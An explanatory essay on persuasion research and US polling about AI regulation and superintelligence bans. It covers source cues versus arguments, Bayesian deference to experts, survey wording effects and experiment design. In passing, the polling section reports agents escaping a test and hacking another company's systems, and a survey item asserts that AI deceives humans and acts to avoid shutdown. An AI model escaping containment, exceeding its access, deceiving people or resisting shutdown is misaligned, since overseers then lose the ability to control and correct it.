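# Public opinion on AI regulation and superintelligence bans: does the source or the argument persuade?

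## The proposals, and the two ways a message can persuade

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build it, and since 2023 scientists, campaigners and politicians have publicly debated whether governments should regulate, pause or ban its development. Most people lack the training to judge the technical side of this debate, and they encounter it mostly through short messages in which a familiar or unfamiliar person takes a position and gives a reason or two. Psychologists have studied such messages since the 1920s, and one of their oldest questions is how much people respond to the speaker and how much to what the speaker says.

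### The proposals

Ordinary AI regulation lets companies keep building more capable systems but sets rules for how they do it. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, is better known for demanding something stronger, but it also proposes typical rules of this kind. The institute is a nonprofit founded in 2014 that campaigns to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The letter calls for public authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic, auditing and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes.

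The letter's main demand was that all AI laboratories pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and research on making existing systems safer and more accurate would continue. The signatories gave their reasons largely as questions about propaganda, the automation of jobs and the loss of control of civilisation, and they pointed out that societies had held back from human cloning and from altering the human germline. They also quoted OpenAI's remark that independent review before training might at some point become important, and said that point had come.

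By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures. The institute's list of prominent signatories begins with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI. Fortune (2023), reporting on the letter when it had just over 1,100 signatures, led with Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. A signature is imperfect evidence of support. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute (2023) conceded that not every signatory agreed with the whole letter, and that some people had maliciously added false names before publication.

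On 22 October 2025 the same organisation, the Future of Life Institute, launched a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and once there is "strong public buy-in". This is a conditional ban, meaning one that would be lifted once stated conditions are met. It has no end date, and the statement does not specify who would certify the consensus or measure the buy-in. Sources disagree about what to call the proposal. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) calls it a ban, while the AI Safety Newsletter, which counted more than 50,000 signatories, called it a moratorium. Russell, who signed it, insisted that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual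 sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

His remark comes from the press release for the launch, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), which bears a later date on the institute's website. The release begins with names, listing directly under the title the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Wozniak and Richard Branson, five Nobel laureates, a former president of Ireland and two actors. It gives brief reasons further down. The actor Stephen Fry warns of a power that people could neither understand nor control. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks superintelligence is unnecessary because controllable tools would bring the benefits. The release also reports a poll showing support for the proposal.

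The statement's preamble gives its reasons in one sentence, ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to threats to national security and possible human extinction. In the next sentence, the organisers say they want to make it "common knowledge" that more and more specialists and prominent people object to the race. By their own account, then, the list of names is a good part of the message.

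### Two routes to persuasion

This invented sentence contains both a source and an argument: "A Nobel laureate wants superintelligence prohibited for now, because nobody knows how to control a machine more capable than its makers." The words "a Nobel laureate" are a source cue, information about who holds or states a position. Everything from "because" onwards is argument content, the reasons and evidence in a message, whoever delivers it. The words in between state the policy. A researcher could replace the laureate with a pop singer, or cut the reason, and see which change affects opinion more. If the sentence began "The Republican leadership wants", the opening words would be a party cue, a source cue that shows where a party or its leader stands. Bannon's and Rice's signatures are close to party cues, although neither signed for a party.

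By the 1970s psychologists had run many experiments of this kind and could find no pattern in them. An expert source sometimes made a message more convincing, sometimes made no difference and sometimes made it less convincing. The best-known explanation for these mixed results is the elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo (1986) set out in seven postulates in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. They start by assuming that people want their attitudes (their general evaluations of people, objects and issues) to be correct, but cannot study every message that reaches them. Petty and Cacioppo use "elaboration" to mean how much a person thinks about the reasons in a message. When a Treasury Secretary proposes a tax reform, for example, one citizen might think it through by recalculating her taxes under the new rules and consulting a lawyer. Another might give it less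 thought and back the plan because he trusts the Secretary, or reject it because he dislikes any tax rise.

Where a person falls on this range depends on both motivation and ability. People are more motivated when an issue will affect them personally, when they feel responsible for the outcome, or when they enjoy thinking. They are more able when they know something about the subject, when the message is clear and when nothing distracts them. Neither is enough alone. A computer science student with no interest in politics may not bother to follow an argument about controlling superintelligence, despite being able to, while a worried parent may badly want to follow it but get lost. Petty and Cacioppo would expect both to fall back on simple signals, such as how eminent the speaker is or how many people agree.

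Petty and Cacioppo call it the central route when people change their attitudes by thinking about the arguments, and the peripheral route when people respond to simple cues and give the arguments little thought. The two routes are the ends of a continuum. Petty and Cacioppo postulate that the less people scrutinise the arguments, the more the cues influence their attitudes, and vice versa.

Central processing can be biased. Someone who loathes technology companies may think hard about a message but put all his effort into finding more support for what he already believes. Argument strength is how convincing people find an argument when they think about it carefully, and researchers usually measure it beforehand on a separate group. More elaboration makes a strong argument more persuasive and a weak one less so, because readers notice the flaws. On this account, a campaign with weak arguments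 and famous supporters would persuade more people if they didn't think carefully about it.

For anyone trying to build lasting support for a law, the model's most important prediction is that attitudes formed by the central route last longer, predict behaviour better and resist later attacks better than attitudes formed by the peripheral route. Petty and Cacioppo attribute this to memory. To weigh an argument, a person has to recall what she already knows about the issue and compare the new claim with it, and she does this again for the next argument. This repetition strengthens the links between her attitude and the reasons for it, so both come to mind more easily when a pollster rings or an opponent objects. She may also remember having thought about the issue and feel surer of her view as a result. Someone who adopted the view because a laureate holds it has made only one such link, so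 she has few reasons to draw on if another laureate disagrees.

The comparison assumes that both people heard the same message and that their attitudes initially changed by the same amount. Petty and Cacioppo also allow that a cue might produce a lasting attitude, but only if people encountered the message and the cue more often. Because they expect the effect of a cue to fade, they treat political posters and repeated advertisements as reminders that may sustain the effect until people vote or buy. They also acknowledge that persuading people through the central route is difficult. The audience has to be willing and able to think about the arguments, and the arguments have to remain convincing after that thought. In real campaigns, the only arguments available may be ones the audience can rebut.

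### What else a source can do

Under Petty and Cacioppo's third postulate, a variable such as the speaker's identity can act as a peripheral cue, act as an argument, or change how much people think and in which direction. Readers of the model often mistakenly equate "peripheral cue" with "source".

A source acts as an argument when facts about it bear on the merits of the case. Petty and Cacioppo define an argument as any information that helps a person judge what she regards as the merits, and people differ about what those are. Their example is a cigarette advertisement that shows riders in the mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy. For teenage smokers who care about their image, the riders may be the argument, while non-smokers of the same age may be swayed briefly by the length of the list. In the publicity for the 2025 statement, one signatory, Mark Beall, urges prudence because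 AI researchers warn of extinction while technology leaders build bunkers. His premises are about who believes what, but he offers them as reasons, and a reader could examine whether the leaders do build bunkers and whether that would show they expect a catastrophe.

A source can also change how carefully people think about a message. Readers who are only moderately interested, or unsure whether the message deserves their time, may decide how much attention to give it based on who wrote it. In a study by Puckett and colleagues, described by Kruglanski and Thompson, people read a message more carefully when its author was socially attractive. An attractive author therefore increased agreement when the arguments were strong and reduced it when they were weak. A famous signatory could likewise reduce support for a proposal with weak arguments.

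The source can also bias how a reader interprets an argument. If a trusted physicist and an unknown blogger make the same ambiguous claim about runaway AI, a reader may find it sober coming from the physicist and overheated coming from the blogger. The source has shaped her response even though she thought about the argument both times. An experimenter who saw only her final attitudes could not tell this apart from simple deference.

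The heuristic-systematic model, developed by the psychologists Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly, allows more for such mixtures. As Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) summarise it in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, systematic processing is the thorough weighing of all useful information, and heuristic processing is the use of simple learned rules such as "experts are usually right". The model resembles the elaboration likelihood model in most respects, but it allows both processes to run at full strength together. Careful thought may then overrule the simple rule, the rule may bias the thought, or their effects may add up. Chaiken and Eagly also hold that a rule works only if a person has learned it, has it in mind at the moment and believes it. Hinton's name will not persuade a listener who thinks that experts can be bought. High stakes can make people search harder for a trustworthy guide as well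 as for good arguments, so an important issue need not weaken source cues. This is relevant to a subject such as human extinction, where the stakes are high and the technical arguments are difficult. Chaiken and Eagly add that accuracy is only one of the things people want. Some want to defend a position they already hold, and some want to express whatever view the people around them will approve of.

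Kruglanski and Thompson go further and deny that there are two routes. In their "unimodel", cues and arguments are two kinds of content handled by one process, in which people draw conclusions from whatever they regard as evidence. In their example, Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, states that freon in household appliances destroys the ozone layer and that governments should therefore ban it. One listener believes that anything that depletes the ozone layer should be banned, and concludes from Smith's claim about freon that it should be banned too. Another has no view about ozone but believes that experts' opinions are valid, and reaches the same conclusion because Smith is an expert. In the older models, the first listener takes the central or systematic route and the second takes the peripheral or heuristic one, but Kruglanski and Thompson see the same "if–then" reasoning in both.

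Kruglanski and Thompson also objected to the evidence for the two older models. They reviewed thirteen of the most cited experiments and judged the source information easier to process than the arguments in every one. In most of them it also came first. A typical participant learned in a line or so that the author was a professor and then read several paragraphs of reasoning. If uninvolved participants relied on the source and involved ones on the arguments, that may only show that uninvolved people read the short, early part. When Kruglanski and Thompson replaced the line with a full-page résumé, the source's expertise mattered more to involved readers than to uninvolved ones, the reverse of the usual finding.

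Petty and Cacioppo can reply to this objection that they always let a source serve as an argument and never claimed cues had to be simple. For instance, they count it as peripheral when a listener reasons that a speaker must be honest because he argues against his own interests, even though that takes some thought. Readers of the 2023 letter could reason the same way about its quotation from OpenAI. But if listeners can reason at length about a speaker, as this reply accepts, then the distinction between source and argument is not the same as the distinction between little thought and much thought, and an experiment on the first does not settle the second. The 2025 signatory list shows the difference. A reader who recognises Prince Harry can react to his name without effort, but to see why Bengio's name should count, the same reader has to know or find out what Bengio has done and ask whether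 that work bears on the danger in question.

### When deferring to a source is reasonable

Trusting experts can be consistent with probability theory, even though talk of cues and shortcuts can make it sound like a lapse. Bayes' rule gives how strongly a person should believe a claim after receiving evidence, based on how strongly she believed it before and how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true or if it were false. That evidence can be an argument, but it can also be the mere fact that somebody issued a warning.

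Suppose that a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that some AI project is dangerous. She knows of an expert who would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and with probability 0.4 if it were not, so he is a rather jumpy expert. He warns. In a hundred cases like this one the danger would be real in 20, and he would warn in 16 of them. It would be absent in 80, and he would warn in 32 of those. Of his 48 warnings, 16 would be right:

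P(danger | warning) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.48 ≈ 0.33

Her belief should rise from 20% to about 33%, even though she has heard no reasons. The figures are invented, and the rise comes from the ratio of 0.8 to 0.4. If an expert warned equally often whether or not there was a danger, the ratio would be one, and his warning should not change her belief.

The same arithmetic applies to long lists of signatories. If a second expert with the same record reaches the same view separately, the listener's 33% should rise to 50%. If the second expert signed only because the first had, it should stay at 33%. Fifty thousand signatures are therefore worth much less, as evidence of danger, than fifty thousand separate investigations would be, and a celebrity with no knowledge of the field adds next to nothing on that point. (He might add a little on the statement's second condition,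 public buy-in, since he is a member of the public and may speak for others.)

The effects of argument and source also combine. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, describe a small network in which what a source reports depends both on whether the claim is true and on whether the source is reliable. Suppose the listener again starts out 20% confident that the danger is real. A reliable source gives a strong argument for the danger with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it is not, and a weak argument with probability 0.6 if it is real and 0.4 if it is not. An unreliable source gives each argument with probability 0.5, whether or not the danger is real.

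| Argument she hears | Belief if she is 90% sure the source is reliable | Belief if she is only 30% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 58% | 28% |
| Weak | 26% | 22% |

Improving the argument gains more than 30 percentage points with the trusted source and about 6 with the distrusted one. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the level of another. Hahn and colleagues describe the relation as multiplicative and report two experiments consistent with it. Where it holds, persuasion can't be divided into fixed shares for the source and the argument. Campaigners who make startling claims also lose some of their listeners' trust. In the top left cell, the listener has heard something she thought unlikely, so by the same rule her confidence that the source is reliable should slip from 90% to about 81%, even as her fear of the danger grows.

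Bayes' rule describes how people ought to revise their beliefs, but only experiments can show whether they do. In *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, Madsen and Wong (2023) found that the Bayesian model fit better, but they varied how much a fictional shopper knew and cared, not how motivated their participants were.

The rule also covers only part of what the public has to decide, because it applies to beliefs about facts, such as how likely researchers are to lose control of a system they have built. A person who accepts an expert's estimate of that risk still has to weigh it against jobs, new medicines that a ban might delay or prevent, and the chance that another country presses ahead. Expertise in machine learning gives nobody special authority on how to weigh these, so a listener can reasonably accept Hinton's view of the danger and still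 make up her own mind about the ban.

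## Support for regulation and bans in polls, and how wording changes it

Most American adults already want tighter control of AI, but how much support a poll finds depends a good deal on the question. On 30 September 2026, one polling organisation reported 86% support for one restriction on AI companies and 30% for another. The two questions proposed different restrictions and offered different alternatives.

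### The Future of Life Institute's poll

The most direct evidence on a superintelligence ban comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. It published its poll on 19 October 2025, three days before it launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and Hardin put the result in the title of the press release. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that 64% of adults oppose developing superhuman AI, either for good or until developers can prove it safe and controllable. It also reports that 73% favour robust regulation and 5% are content with fast, unregulated development.

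Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm, interviewed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The 64% and the 5% come from one question, on which each person chose a single position. The options ranged from never developing superhuman AI, through developing it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe, to developing it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% said never and 34% said only after confirmation. Bryson Gillette classed another 16% as "ambiguous" and 16% as "bought in", which means they chose normal business processes or full speed. The institute's 5% covers only the people who want full speed. Those who chose normal business processes could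 fairly claim to support the status quo too, so 16% is a better figure for its supporters.

The 73% is the share who supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, which 12% opposed. It comes from a separate list of approaches to advanced AI, which people rated one by one from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". On the same list, 64% supported an "immediate pause" until developers prove the technology safe. The headline figure is also 64%, but it comes from a different question.

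None of these items matches the statement that the institute launched three days later. The closest measure of support for the conditional ban is the 34% who chose the option that required confirmation of safety, but not scientific consensus or public buy-in.

The questionnaire also did some informing of its own. Respondents read a definition of superhuman AI close to the usual one for superintelligence, then learned that Meta and OpenAI intend to build it and that many AI researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They read that proponents promise enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. They rated six benefits and six risks, including human extinction, as reasons for or against development. If the question about a ban came afterwards, as it does in the published report, people answered it with both extinction and the end of disease fresh in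 their minds. The passage about AI researchers is a small persuasive message in itself, with a source cue and a reason. (Some pollsters went further in 2023 and told people who had signed the call for a pause.)

### Independent polls from September 2026

In the second half of September 2026, news organisations and a university ran four polls on the pace of AI. AI executives had just called for a slowdown, and OpenAI had disclosed over the summer that its agents had escaped a test and hacked into another company's systems.

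Most Americans want to slow AI development and very few want to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which is based on a survey with YouGov. Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults whether slowing down would be good or bad (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered respondents four views of what AI companies should do about the pace of development, and asked separately about safety standards. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which asked people to judge the speed of development without choosing a policy.

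| Poll | What people could say | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Positions on developing superhuman AI | Never 30%; only once confirmed controllable and safe 34%; normal business or full speed 16% |
| CBS News and YouGov | Stop AI completely, slow it down, or other views | Most for slowing, very few for stopping |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Slowing AI is good, bad, or not sure | Good 55%; bad 13% |
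| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options on pace | Stop powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated 30%; slow down 47% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Require independent safety standards, even if that slows development | Support 86%; oppose 9% |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | AI is developing too fast, at about the right pace, or too slowly | Too fast 64%; right pace about 25%; too slowly 8% |

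The answers all lean towards caution, but they cannot be ranked on a single scale of severity. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% would stop powerful systems, while 64% backed an "immediate pause" in Bryson Gillette's poll a year earlier. Bryson Gillette's respondents rated the pause by itself and could support heavy regulation as well. Since 73% supported heavy regulation and 64% supported the pause, at least 37% must have supported both. Quinnipiac's respondents had to pick one option, and 47% preferred the milder one. Quinnipiac also asked about evaluating safety where Bryson Gillette asked about proving it, and the two surveys described the technology differently. The 34-point gap therefore does not measure how much support a proposal loses by using the word "stop".

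Polls that ask people to choose between careful and fast AI development get similar results. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll in which 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% in the 2025 Axios Harris poll wanted to get AI right even if progress is slower, while 23% wanted rapid advance. In a Fox News poll reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), eight in ten chose care and two in ten chose speed. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73% favored safe and responsible development and 23% favored staying ahead of the rest of the world.

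The AI Policy Institute advocates a more cautious path for AI and Fox News has no such mission, but their polls got similar results, so sponsor bias is unlikely to explain the majority. The wording the polls share may better explain why the majority is so large, because few people will say they are against being careful, responsible or right.

### Why a conditional ban is more popular than a complete stop

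A person can back a ban on superintelligence and still want AI to continue, because the ban would not take away any tools people use now. Stopping AI completely would affect those tools, which Bryson Gillette found 46% of adults use at least weekly. People are also warier of more capable systems. The Future of Life Institute found that 17% think expert-level AI, which would match skilled professionals across many tasks, should never be developed, compared with the 30% who think this about superhuman AI.

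Of the 64% of adults who opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions, slightly over half (34% of all adults) would allow it after confirmation that it can be controlled. The other 30% reject it in all circumstances. Together with the 16% who are content with normal business or full speed, the 34% bring the share of adults who accept superhuman AI in some circumstances to half. Both a campaigner for the ban and a company promising rigorous safety tests can claim the 34% as supporters.

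These people want AI's benefits. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and CBS News found optimism about scientific advances alongside worry about jobs. Daniel Colson, who directs the AI Policy Institute, told TIME that voters do not see stopping AI as an option but think giving the industry free rein is risky, so they look for something in between. This fits Quinnipiac's results, where slowing down was 17 points more popular than stopping.

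Polls that don't ask about proof of safety can't separate people who oppose superintelligence until it is shown to be safe from people who would oppose it even then. Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026, and 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported the figure shortly before the midterm elections. If opinion was still divided as it was in 2025, many of those 58% would drop their opposition once someone showed that the system was safe. An older YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, described in PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, found 63% in favour of regulation that actively prevents superintelligence, but it didn't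 separate the two groups either.

Support for bundled proposals is even harder to interpret. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to halt advanced AI until a new federal regulator has set rules. The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal, and over two-thirds agreed with it, according to Common Dreams. That total doesn't separate people who care only about the regulator from people who care only about the ban.

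### Opinions people hold weakly

People will answer survey questions on subjects they have hardly considered, putting together a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind, such as a film, a headline or the previous question. Bryson Gillette describes Americans' knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep", and only about half of its respondents had thought about AI's long-term effects with any frequency.

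Many people give no opinion on AI when a poll lets them, which suggests that their views are weak. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 39% called AI's impact on society negative and 11% called it positive, while the other half were unsure or gave no answer. A month later, Ipsos asked a similar question for ABC News and the Washington Post. In that poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, leaving almost no one undecided, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The questions were not identical, and some people may have made up their minds in between, but half the country probably didn't form a settled view of AI in four weeks. Most of the difference more likely comes from people who choose a side only when pressed.

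How polls handle uncertain respondents also affects apparent trends. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* uses data from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, a repeated study of American attitudes. In 2023, 49% of its respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. AP-NORC's 64% in 2026 looks like a rise of 15 points, but AP-NORC recorded almost nobody as uncertain. Excluding uncertain respondents raises the 2023 figure to 60%, so the real rise may be about 4 or 5 points, which differences between the two samples could explain. Results also varied within September 2026. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported that only half of voters in another poll that month said AI was moving too fast.

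People can also see good reasons both for and against developing superhuman AI. About two-thirds of Bryson Gillette's respondents thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop it, and about two-thirds thought that human extinction was a good reason not to, so at least about a third must have agreed with both. Their answers about a ban may depend on which reason they have in mind when asked.

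The AI Policy Institute's 2023 polling suggests that a little extra information can change some answers. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. With more detailed wording, support for slowing stayed at 72%, while support for speeding up rose to 15%. The additional support probably came from people without a preference.

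In a persuasion experiment, weak opinions tend to make both source cues and arguments look powerful, because there is little prior conviction to overcome. But when opinions are weak, there is also reason to doubt that the change will last beyond the survey. If many people would answer differently on another day for no particular reason, that noise also means the experimenter needs a larger sample to detect the message's effect.

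### Agreement bias

Some respondents tend to agree with whatever they are asked, out of politeness or to save effort. Yes-or-no questions that state only one side encourage this. In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), Bullfinch Group asked whether AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. Respondents inclined to agree would back the requirement, but they might just as readily have agreed that companies should be free to release products without delay.

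In Bryson Gillette's poll, some people who knew little about AI presumably approved of several incompatible policies when they rated each one separately. Bryson Gillette scored 2,000 people on sixteen questions about what AI can already do, and about 300 fell into the lowest group. Of these low scorers, 39% supported "unrestricted development" when they rated it by itself, but only 23% chose either of the permissive positions when they had to pick one position on superhuman AI. Heavy regulation was still the approach they supported most. The change in wording from "advanced" to "superhuman" AI could explain part of the gap.

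Agreement bias is less of a problem for an experiment than for a poll, because it raises support about equally among people who saw a message and people who did not. It still makes the measured effect smaller. If a fifth of the sample would approve of any proposal, and a message moves everyone else by 10 points on average, the experimenter will measure an effect of 8 points. Researchers can reduce the problem by making people choose between two opposing statements, or by asking half of them about a ban and the other half about permission.

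### Ceiling effects

A ceiling effect arises when so many people already give the most favourable answer that a survey cannot register much further increase. With 86% in favour of independent safety standards, a supportive message can raise support by at most 14 points, while a hostile one can lower it by up to 86. If each message converts one in ten of the people it could convert, support rises to 87.4% or falls to 77.4%. The hostile message then appears about six times as powerful, although both were equally persuasive.

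Small effects also require larger samples to detect. A researcher would need about 9,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the supportive message's 1.4-point rise at the usual threshold of statistical significance. The hostile message's 8.6-point fall would require a little over 300 per group. An ordinary survey experiment would therefore detect the effect of the hostile message but miss that of the supportive one.

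The ceiling can also make comparisons of sources with arguments misleading. If a laureate's name and a good argument would each persuade most of the people still opposed to safety standards, either one alone would bring support close to the maximum, and adding the other would make little difference. A reader could mistake this interaction for evidence that famous names stop people from attending to reasons, when it arises because few opponents were left to persuade.

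The problem is worst in audiences that already lean one way. Hart Research polled 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six states between 26 October and 3 November 2026, and 88% wanted a presidential candidate to promise a comprehensive AI law in the first year in office. Segye Ilbo's *美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해* reported the poll, which participants had discussed at an event run by a group that supports regulation. A message in favour of such a law could not raise support much further among these voters. A question like Quinnipiac's on stopping powerful systems would suit an experiment better, because 30% support that option and the share could rise or fall. Asking how strongly people feel can also help, but only somewhat, since 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents already called guardrails "very important".

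Earlier persuasion may also partly explain majorities this large. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 69% said they had kept up with reports of leading AI companies' calls for slower development. An experimenter who now tells people about those calls is repeating something most of them have already heard. A small effect would then reflect only the added influence of one more repetition, and could badly understate how much the news changed opinions when people first heard it.

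Steven Kull, who directs the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, concluded from a 2025 survey of 1,202 adults that the public is wary of government regulation but more wary of AI without constraints. A message against regulation could therefore appeal to a doubt that many supporters of regulation already have. Most of the poll questions above don't mention that doubt. Quinnipiac's question on standards does mention a drawback, slower development, but the 77% who want AI companies to slow down or stop may see that as a benefit.

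### Trust and knowledge as predictors

People who want to restrict superhuman AI differ from others in whom they trust. In Bryson Gillette's poll, respondents classed as "bought in" to developing superhuman AI get more of their information from AI companies, count those companies among the sources they trust on safety, and think technology companies should decide how to develop it. The 64% who are "not bought in" name university researchers as a trusted source and are the most likely to trust nobody. In Quinnipiac's national poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted independent standards for those companies.

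People may oppose superintelligence because sources they trust warned them about it, but the influence could also run the other way. Someone who already fears superintelligence has reason to distrust the companies building it, and may say they trust whoever seems to share the fear. Other differences between people could produce both attitudes. The people who are not bought in are older than average and more often women, and 27% of them have never used AI tools. Those who are bought in are younger, two-thirds male and much more likely to work in technology. A man who writes software may trust AI companies and want their products for reasons unrelated to any message he has heard.

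The link between knowledge and caution also depends on how knowledge is measured. Among people who scored high on Bryson Gillette's test of what AI can already do, 72% were not bought in to superhuman AI, against 49% of low scorers. The Future of Life Institute describes people with more AI knowledge as demanding tighter safeguards. But part of the link comes from the test itself, which gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and take action to avoid being shut down. A worried person who guesses the worst gets those items right, so the result may not mean that informing the public would increase support for a ban. When people rated their own knowledge instead, self-described experts were more open to development.

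The trust figures also fit poorly with the idea that trusted scientists created the majority. People who are bought in and people who are not both name university researchers as a source they trust on AI safety, so trust in those researchers does little to distinguish the two groups. The share of people who trust nobody is highest among opponents, which would be odd if warnings from trusted sources had produced most of the opposition.

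## Experiments that separate the source from the argument

Polls can't show whether warnings from trusted scientists made people oppose superintelligence, because people choose whom they listen to. Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding at random who reads what. In the usual method, described in EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, researchers treat any difference between the groups' answers as the effect of what they read plus some random noise. With enough people, the groups will on average be alike in age, politics and fear of AI, so none of these can account for the difference.

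### Building the experiment

In the invented sentence from earlier, a Nobel laureate wants superintelligence prohibited because nobody knows how to control it. To measure the effect of the source, the experimenter changes only the attribution, so that half the readers see "A pop singer" instead of "A Nobel laureate". If average support for the ban is 5 points higher among people who read the laureate's version, that difference is the effect of the laureate compared with the singer, for readers of this argument. The result also depends on the singer, who might irritate people and make the laureate look persuasive even if the laureate persuaded nobody. Comparing the laureate with a scientist, a journalist or no named source would give different figures.

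To measure the effect of the argument, the experimenter keeps the laureate as the source and changes the reason he gives. A weak version might end "because a friend of his finds clever machines unsettling". Both versions should propose the same policy and be about equally long and easy to read, so that they differ only in the quality of the reason.

Two separate experiments of this kind would measure the laureate's effect only when the argument is good, so they would not show whether his name helps more or less when the argument is bad. A factorial experiment, which randomises two or more features independently, can show this because it tests every combination. Here there are four messages: laureate with good reason, laureate with bad reason, singer with good reason, and singer with bad reason. This design need not require extra participants, because the experimenter uses every answer twice,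 once to compare the sources and once to compare the arguments.

Another group should read no message and just answer the question about the ban. Without this group, the experimenter can learn that the laureate did better than the singer, but not whether either changed anyone's opinion. Some experimenters would also want a group that reads the laureate's position without a reason, because all four messages state a position and people may react to that alone.

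### A model experiment

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) independently varied the source, the argument and how much the issue would affect the listener. The issue was a university examination, not AI, but few experiments show so clearly how to separate the effect of the source from that of the argument.

The participants were 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri, who earned course credit. Each sat in a cubicle and could not see or hear the others. The experimenters told them that the new chancellor was considering policy changes and had asked several people and groups for statements. The psychology department, they said, was helping to rate recordings of these statements for broadcast on campus radio. This cover story gave the students a reason to listen unrelated to persuasion. They all heard the same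 man argue, through headphones, that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating.

Half the students had read that the changes would come the following year, so the examination could affect them, and the other half that the changes would come in ten years. Half learned that the tape was based on a report by a class at a local high school, and half that the report came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor. The strong version of the argument relied on statistics and other evidence, such as a claim that the examinations had reversed falling test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author's who had taken such an examination and now held a prestigious academic post.

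Both versions deliberately contained eight arguments. Chaiken (1980) had earlier varied the number of arguments and how likeable the speaker was. People who were involved in the issue responded more to six arguments than to two and ignored the speaker's likeability, while uninvolved people responded to likeability and ignored the number of arguments. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman objected that a listener can notice that there are many arguments without thinking about any of them, so the number could work as a simple cue. They therefore kept the number constant and varied the quality. They tested a pool of arguments beforehand, then chose strong ones from those that mostly prompted favourable thoughts and weak ones from those that mostly prompted objections.

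The students rated the proposed examination on two sets of scales, and the experimenters standardised and averaged the two sets of ratings. One point on the resulting index is roughly one standard deviation. Eighteen other students gave their opinions without hearing any message.

| Message | Examination next year | Examination in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
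| Strong arguments, school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |
| No message | −0.18 | −0.18 |

Among students who might face the examination, strong arguments produced attitudes about 1.1 units more favourable than weak ones, averaged over the two sources. Attributing the arguments to the commission instead of the school class added only about 0.1. Among students who would have left by the time the examination began in ten years, the commission added about 0.7 and strong arguments added about 0.3. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman concluded that personal relevance partly determines which route people take.

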